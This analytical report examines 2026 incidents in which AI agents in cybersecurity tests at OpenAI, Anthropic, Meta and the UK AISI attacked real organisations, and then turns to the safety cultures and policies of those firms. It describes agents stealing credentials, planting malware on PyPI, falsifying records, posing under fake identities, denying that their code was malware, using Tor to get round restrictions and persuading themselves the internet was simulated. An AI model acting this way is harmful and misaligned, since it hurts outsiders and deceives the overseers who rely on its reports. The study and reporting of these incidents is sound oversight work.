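Wijk and colleagues write that they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them, though they saw no sign of it. They also admit in a footnote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI had planned for only two days on site but twice invited the researchers back to see more data. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt wrote that the researchers' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit. A shorter investigation might therefore have got those aims wrong.

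Wijk and colleagues were independent enough to contradict OpenAI, their host, in places. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to falsify records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use different logs, but this is not clear from either report.

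Everything publicly known about who at OpenAI saw what in May, June and July comes from the company itself, which published none of its employees' messages or reasoning. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents either. The investigators of the Challenger disaster and the Uber crash could question managers and read internal records. The outside investigators of this breach, which led one company to call the police about another, had no such powers and did not look at the managers at all.

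In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve its internal documents. Those documents may show why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

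## Similar failures at Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Within two weeks, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had each reported that agents in their own hacking tests had attacked outsiders, and Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. The Anthropic and AISI cases are a harder test than OpenAI's of the claim that poor competence or safety culture causes these failures, because both organisations have strong reputations for taking AI risk seriously.

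### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online, and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open.

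Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking login credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it worked out that the company was real and carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 planted malicious code on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. To open an account, it needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. When those failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. The code was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would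 be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

The third model, which Anthropic has not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July, and found nothing else as serious.

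The company also withdrew its July diagnosis that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which it had based on Claude's statements that it believed everything was simulated. To check this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI run and gave it clearer signs that the internet was real. It admitted more readily that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The unreleased model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. Besides the open connection, Anthropic now blames the models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue and their recklessness about harm while pursuing a task.

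### Meta's case

Meta has disclosed much less. According to Willison, its spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a security flaw at another company. IBM reports that Irregular said the model had neither escaped from a sandbox nor used a sophisticated attack. Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* reports that The Information's sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the victim's internal systems, but that Meta confirmed neither claim. Meta told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*).

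### The UK institute's test

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. To compare two simulated networks, AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

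In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It seems to have mistaken the project for one connected to its task. It researched the project's maintainers and emailed them under invented identities. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second fake account to vouch for the code, and planned to wait a few minutes first so that the support would look independent. A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but thought that several cases had come close to causing it.

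The 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from nine of its 43 runs (21%), and the two by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one of its 35 (3%). If the models were equally prone to such behaviour and the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The gap is therefore only moderate evidence that Anthropic's model was more prone to such behaviour.

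AISI's own mistakes also contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve without going out of bounds. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when their instructions were correct.

### Different mistakes with a common gap

| | Anthropic | Meta | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Supplier involved | Irregular | Irregular | None reported |
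| Usual safeguards | Off | Not disclosed | Hacking filters off |
| Monitoring | Mostly samples checked afterwards | Not disclosed | General network monitoring |
| Longest time unnoticed | About seven months | Not disclosed | Up to three days |
| How it came to light | Search prompted by OpenAI's announcement | Not disclosed | Automatic security alert |

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating these cases as the same failure. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, while Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs by accident and AISI had done so deliberately. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Martin said that all the cases lacked monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring."

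Monitoring was largely but not entirely absent. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, and the UK AI Security Institute's general monitoring eventually raised an alarm. Monitoring would not have been enough by itself, since OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach and let the test continue.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI models, calls AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agrees that it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Willison was surprised that AISI had placed no restrictions on the agents' network access, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets.

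AISI had a sound reason for wanting realistic conditions, since a real attacker would have the internet. But it could have limited internet access without removing it, using the fine-grained network controls it already had in all its other evaluations. OpenAI had similarly run its hacking tests without monitors that it already used on other work. AISI says that it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". NASA had come to accept O-ring damage in much the same way. AISI also had a warning from OpenAI's announcement, which came four days before AISI's agents began misbehaving.

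Neither Anthropic nor AISI had clearly told its agents what they were not allowed to do. Anthropic wrongly told its agents that there was no internet access and did not specify which systems they could attack. AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid attacks on real people. Clearer instructions might have helped in some cases. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 attack with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. However, OpenAI's agents ignored clear instructions.

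Irregular's role is relevant to the argument that a developer can borrow its methods of control, because Anthropic and Meta both relied on this specialist company and the same kind of error then affected both. Anthropic could have checked before each test that the environments were offline, but neither it nor Irregular noticed until July that they weren't.

Both Anthropic and AISI protected themselves better than they protected everyone else. Anthropic ran the tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and AISI's sandboxes isolated the agents from the rest of the institute. These barriers held, but neither organisation had one between the agents and the public. This fits the objection from self-interest, although habit is a likelier explanation than selfishness. Security staff traditionally worry about attackers getting into their own network, and a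 test against an imaginary company looks harmless if nobody expects the agent to find a real one.

### Training errors in a firm that understood the danger

Anthropic also made mistakes in training, not only in tests. It tries not to let a model's chain of thought affect the reward, since that could teach the model to hide its plans, but it has repeatedly let this happen by accident.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the development of Claude Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors dangerous for that model, but said they reflected a "standard of rigor" too low for more capable ones. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes had exposed its chain of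 thought to the reward process. The same fault had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate and much smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6, and before that, the company had been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this exposure in Opus 4.

Redwood Research estimates that one person should have been able to notice the 8% error in a few hours, for example by checking 100 random samples of what the reward process received. With an 8% error rate, the chance that all 100 would look fine is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would almost certainly have missed the earlier error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000.

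Redwood Research says it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic. It does not consider these errors typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company did not rely much on the chain of thought in arguing that its models were safe. Even so, finding one such error should have led Anthropic to look for others.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists lapses that the company disclosed in its August risk report. They include the exposed reasoning, direct training on misaligned behaviour, and a case of unmonitored agents having access to sensitive resources. The report also disclosed that for eleven months, filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors, as The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

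Anthropic had made serious efforts to prevent such lapses. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But it had been creating tasks faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledges that the security drive overlooked evaluations.

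Anthropic tested what could happen without this quality control by training a model on 80 faulty tasks from its own collection. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. The result is useful experimental evidence that careless training can make a system harder to control, since most of the other evidence comes from case studies. The experiment was extreme, though, because a careless developer would mix faulty tasks with many sound ones.

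Few companies have written more about the danger of uncontrolled AI than Anthropic, so these failures are hard to blame on indifference or ignorance of the stakes. Its April risk assessment concentrated on a model that misuses its position inside an organisation, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere. The company had thought much less about an agent that would attack a stranger to pass a test. This failure of foresight was about how agents behave under test conditions rather than about society, and AISI made a similar mistake. Concern about consequences gave both organisations a reason to be careful, but they still needed to check network connections and assign people to watch the logs.

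### Whether concern improved detection

At Anthropic, the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three incidents for about three months. Nobody stopped the agents, whose runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. The incidents were therefore losses of control in the same sense as the Hugging Face breach.

In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. The timing supports him, because Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement and then found the first three incidents within two days. Mowshowitz uses the same failure to question Anthropic's assurance that it would notice if its models misbehaved inside the company. He overstates the failure slightly by treating all 141,006 runs as having had open internet access, when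 Anthropic says only that Claude could have obtained it, but his point doesn't depend on how many runs had access.

AISI did much better. On the morning of 28 July, its security team received an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

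AISI was partly lucky to notice the problem when it did. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, and AISI might have taken longer to notice if the agent had used an ordinary connection. But AISI's staff recognised that the problem was serious and had the authority to stop the test at once, which reflects competence and culture more than luck.

In an initial scan of its own tests, the nonprofit evaluator METR found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside (METR, 2026). An initial scan is not conclusive, however, because Anthropic's first scan missed an incident.

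### Whether it improved candour

The evidence on disclosure is more favourable. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the attacks, so the company could probably have kept quiet. It told them three days after identifying the last incident, and told the public three days after that. AISI informed GitHub before publishing its report, which came out a week after its alert.

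According to Willison, Google learned in July that its Gemini models had broken into real companies, but disclosed this only when the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google's explanation was that the models had done no harm and had stopped as soon as they identified the companies as real. Anthropic could have said something similar about its unreleased model. Meta confirmed its case the same day The Information reported it.

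Anthropic's candour had limits. It published its first diagnosis, which was more flattering than its later one, before running the experiments that undermined it. Casar complained that the company had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions, including whether the three incidents were the only ones. A week after his letter, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and published the full Mythos 5 transcript. It had found the missing runs in August, but its long statement of 31 August still referred to three incidents, though it may not have confirmed the fourth by then.

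OpenAI's disclosure had also made it easier for Anthropic to be candid, because Anthropic was no longer the first company to admit to such a failure. A more demanding test is whether a company reports embarrassing errors that nobody else has reported and no outsider could discover. Anthropic's admissions about its training meet that standard, and both Redwood Research and Mowshowitz criticise the errors but credit the company for disclosing them. This openness is also one reason a simple count of known incidents would be unfair to Anthropic.

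METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. METR appears not to have published its findings yet. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which came out in October, is separate and much more limited. The reviewers saw only the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

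As written, these terms are considerably better than the six days OpenAI gave its outside investigators. Access to employees matters most, because it could show whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw warning signs before July. AISI also said in August it intended to work with METR on an outside review.

### Whether it improved repair

Anthropic and AISI both changed the practices that had failed. Anthropic built a system that blocks an agent's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. Its outside testers must now check that the sandbox is sealed and that each task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of factual claims that might be false. AISI is introducing live monitoring and checking that its tasks are solvable. Open internet access is no longer standard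 in AISI's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These measures address the specific mistakes made in July, and most were available beforehand. The repeated training errors suggest the improvement may not last, because Anthropic had already fixed one without finding the next.

The models themselves seem to have improved, but not enough. In a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. The newer models misbehaved only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would act on the real internet.

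Anthropic also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the original incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. A set of monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack on PyPI, because the model's reasoning led them, too, to treat the situation as not real.

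## Commercial pressure and safety decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their own technology could cause a catastrophe, and they compete to sell it. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, also played a part.

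Ignorance of the stakes therefore can't explain why both companies' agents attacked outsiders in 2026, but commercial pressure might. If it does, it would have reduced the effort the companies put into safety before the failures. Whether they increased that effort afterwards, and who or what made them, is a separate question.

### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The promise did not cover capacity added later, so if the company's total had doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen to 2.5% after three years.

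OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after ten months, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) quotes Leike's complaint that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

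Salib argues that people who believed AI was deadly serious would give up such influential jobs only if OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety. But they could also have left because they had lost a power struggle. Six months earlier, the board, with Sutskever's support, had tried to remove Altman, and the members most concerned with safety lost their seats. Leike could also continue the same work elsewhere, and he soon joined Anthropic. His complaint about computing power is better evidence than his resignation, because it is specific and somebody with access to OpenAI's records could check it.

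Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had already left OpenAI, saying he had lost trust in its leadership. In July 2024 an anonymous employee told The Washington Post that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", according to techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*. OpenAI denied cutting corners. That October, Miles Brundage resigned and the company broke up the team he advised, which worked on the world's readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Steven Adler, a safety researcher, also left and called the race to AGI a risky gamble, Fortune (2025) reported.

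OpenAI's latest reorganisation affected its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, which added the denial to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. But TNW (2026) and OpenAI both describe separate leaders for areas such as biological and cyber risk, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, now works on self-improving AI.

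TNW makes a reasonable case for the change. Staff can treat a central risk team as a place to file warnings, and its members may work too far from the models to understand them. Putting the specialists beside the engineers could fix both problems, but it leaves no single team that sees every kind of risk. The July breach happened partly because the people who handled the later warnings didn't know about the earlier ones. However, OpenAI still had a Preparedness team throughout those weeks, and it didn't prevent the breach. Jain could now connect such warnings if staff are required to report them to her.

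### Robinson's case against trial and error

OpenAI has long defended a strategy it calls iterative deployment, releasing a series of models and learning from how people use each one. Mowshowitz quotes the company's reasoning in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, which would have made rehearsal the only way to prepare. It now expects gradual progress, so it considers studying the current system the best way to make the next one safe. On this view, OpenAI was too cautious when it withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019.

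Brundage accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about GPT-2. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that the new approach would lead the company to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would put the burden of proof on those who want to delay a release, as NASA put it on those who wanted to delay the Challenger launch.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and extended this criticism to the whole company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises his essay in The Atlantic, using quotations published by TechCrunch. Robinson argued that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to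 operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection to stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He said that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

Guaranteed failures are tolerable if they stay small and the company learns quickly. Suppose each new generation of models doubles the damage a failure would do, while lessons from the previous generation cut the chance of failure by 20%. The expected damage then grows by 60% per generation, or about tenfold over five generations. To keep it constant, the company would have to halve the chance of failure every generation. Nobody knows the real rates, but Robinson's argument depends on the damage growing faster than the chance of failure falls. The argument is strongest for irreversible failures, since a company can't learn from those.

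Planning ahead also has limits. The nuclear industry had layers of protection before Three Mile Island and still learned a great deal from the accident. OpenAI could also point out that few people would have predicted that agents would build their own message board. But iterative deployment is meant to teach a company how the public uses its products, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July breach. OpenAI had applied the same habit of fixing problems afterwards to its internal research, where the risk fell on strangers who were not its customers.

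Robinson was responsible for some of OpenAI's safety reporting, so he has reason to blame the culture around him. He had also hired a public relations firm, although he wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. However, OpenAI has documented his main example, the July breach, in detail. He also wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

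### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI had already done both by the time Pusateri said this. After the July breach, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. In late August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while it tested its safeguards and models on a smaller scale. It said the work had come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

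These were expensive decisions for a company preparing to go public, but they may not have been entirely voluntary. In July, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the agents behind the breach might have passed a danger level at which OpenAI's policy required a pause. OpenAI also said it was tightening its safeguards partly because its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, so it might have slowed down somewhat even without the breach.

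The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety tests can now stop a launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved it, and that Jain said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o because users liked it, despite its own testers' doubts.

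The decision also had a limited commercial cost, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI made it while outsiders were watching the company unusually closely. State attorneys general had asked it to keep its records of the July breach, and the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, AI executives met President Trump to discuss the technology. A similar decision made under less scrutiny, when nobody outside would have known about the bad test results, would be better evidence about OpenAI's culture.

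### Anthropic's rewritten policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which was meant to settle such conflicts in advance. If a model became capable of certain dangerous things, such as helping to make biological weapons, the company would have to put stricter safeguards in place. Like the error budgets that internet companies use to keep their services reliable, this was a commitment made before the pressure arrived. Anthropic has revised it many times, as Anthropic (2026) records in its change log:

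| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allowed six months between evaluations instead of three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removed more kinds of insider from the threats its stricter security standard must withstand |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced many fixed commitments with public goals; added regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified when AI counts as dramatically speeding up research; stated that the company may pause at any time |
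| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Some of these changes relaxed rules that Anthropic was finding hard to meet. It allowed more time between evaluations after completing one set three days late, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. It narrowed the security standard in the same month it first applied the standard to a model. Either change could be sensible, but a company that keeps adjusting its rules to fit its practice can move away from its original standards without ever breaking a rule. Other changes strengthened outside checks. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave its staff more ways to report suspected violations of the policy.

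The February rewrite was much the largest change. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended.
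- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety.
- **Safeguards that no company can build alone.** RAND, a research institute, had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its reasoning resembles the race model, in which a careful team that holds back alone may lose to a less careful one.

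Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But this commitment lapsed while competitors kept going, which is when a promise to stop is most valuable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company wouldn't keep. It describes the new reports as valuable but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

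Anthropic says the old policy forced it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, which it applied to its most capable models from May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies soon after Anthropic published the first version. The rewrite of Anthropic's policy is the clearest example at OpenAI or Anthropic of competition weakening a safety commitment, because Anthropic listed competition and politics among its reasons for the change.

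A company can weaken its safety commitments without putting less effort into safety. In the same months, Anthropic discarded some flawed training and temporarily stopped changing its training tasks. The new policy did not require either step, and it would not prevent Anthropic from making the opposite decision next time.

### What the August risk report left out

The risk reports were meant to compensate for the looser commitments by letting outsiders judge the danger. In May 2026, METR published a review of the section on AI that automates AI research in the first report, released in February. The reviewers had initially found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic then agreed to revise it (METR, 2026).

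*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

The public version of that section said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's policy uses a doubling of the rate of progress as a warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this wording with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated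 from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it hid how close that guess was to the threshold. It also implied far more precision than the evidence allowed, because nobody could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the acceleration since October 2025 at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

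METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold in Anthropic's policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the next day, concludes from the public version of the review that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The policy counts progress that the company expects as well as progress it has observed, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic has not yet crossed the threshold.

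Anthropic's public position then changed quickly. In early November, it said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and in an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Possible reasons for the change include outside scrutiny, new evidence inside the company, and securities law, which makes it risky to mislead investors.

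Secrecy from rivals is a more plausible motive for understating the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic than commercial pressure, because investors usually like to hear that a company is improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

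Outsiders have to guess how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. For Anthropic, this is the most useful missing figure, because computing power is scarce and expensive, and a company's use of it shows its priorities much better than its policies do. METR had planned to check Anthropic's division, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Leike's complaint at OpenAI was also about how the company divided its computing power.

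### What employees told reporters

Much of the other evidence about priorities comes from current and former staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and, according to Axios, gave up his equity to leave. He told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Anthropic replied that it was trying to create a "race to the top" on safety and remained true to its vision.

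In November, more than two dozen people told Axios that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies feared some of their unreleased models might never be safe to release. Withholding such a model is cautious, but it does not remove the danger. An unreleased model was behind most of the July breach, and Anthropic's staff use new models internally before release.

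A day later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed people would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine it (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Deliberately handing over authority is different from losing control by accident, and the Axios report does not show that this belief has affected any safety decision. Some of the criticism came from executives at rival companies, who gain if Anthropic looks reckless.

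All this testimony has predictable biases. People who resign are unhappier than people who stay, and reporters look for those with the most alarming accounts. Some former employees move to competitors, as Leike did, or have a professional interest in stricter standards. Adler, for example, who told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed", has co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Coxon's lost equity is good evidence that he believes his claims, but not that they are correct.

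Employees who stay tend to have the opposite biases, because they own shares, want promotion and may fear for their jobs. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage others from talking to outsiders. Specific claims that somebody else has confirmed therefore deserve the most weight. Leike's account of the missing computing power and Robinson's account of repeated failures meet this standard fairly well, but most of what anonymous staff told Axios about the danger of unreleased models does not.

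### Pressure before the failures and scrutiny after them

The best-known safety cutbacks are not clearly linked to the failures. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment more than two years before the Hugging Face breach, and reorganised Preparedness after it. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but the first of its four incidents happened in January. The other three happened partly because an internet connection was left open by mistake, and nothing in the rewrite permitted or encouraged that.

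Commercial pressure could still have contributed in less visible ways. OpenAI already had AI monitors that would probably have caught the July attack, but it was not running them on those tests. Monitors use computing power that researchers could otherwise use to improve models, and OpenAI says it is now devoting significantly more of it to monitoring. Leaving the monitors off to save that power would fit Leike's complaint from 2024. Robinson's description of staff too busy to consider big changes might also explain why nobody connected the May and June warnings. But OpenAI has never said that it left the monitors off because of cost or haste, and no public internal document shows that it did. The launch of GPT-4o's flattering update is a better-documented case of commercial pressure, because employees described how much weight managers gave to the number of returning users.

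There is stronger evidence that incidents led the companies to renew their safety efforts. OpenAI staff saw an agent using the internet without permission in May, but the company continued training until the breach, which it gave as a reason for pausing. Anthropic had the transcripts of its own incidents for months but searched them only after OpenAI's announcement. It also revised its February risk report after criticism from METR. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal check, has been less active. According to Mowshowitz, by August it had not used its new power to request an outside review.

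The breach, the publicity and the questions from officials all came within a few weeks, so it is hard to say which of them changed OpenAI's behaviour. If the breach alone was enough, the company would also respond to future failures that stay secret, but if publicity was the main cause, it might not.

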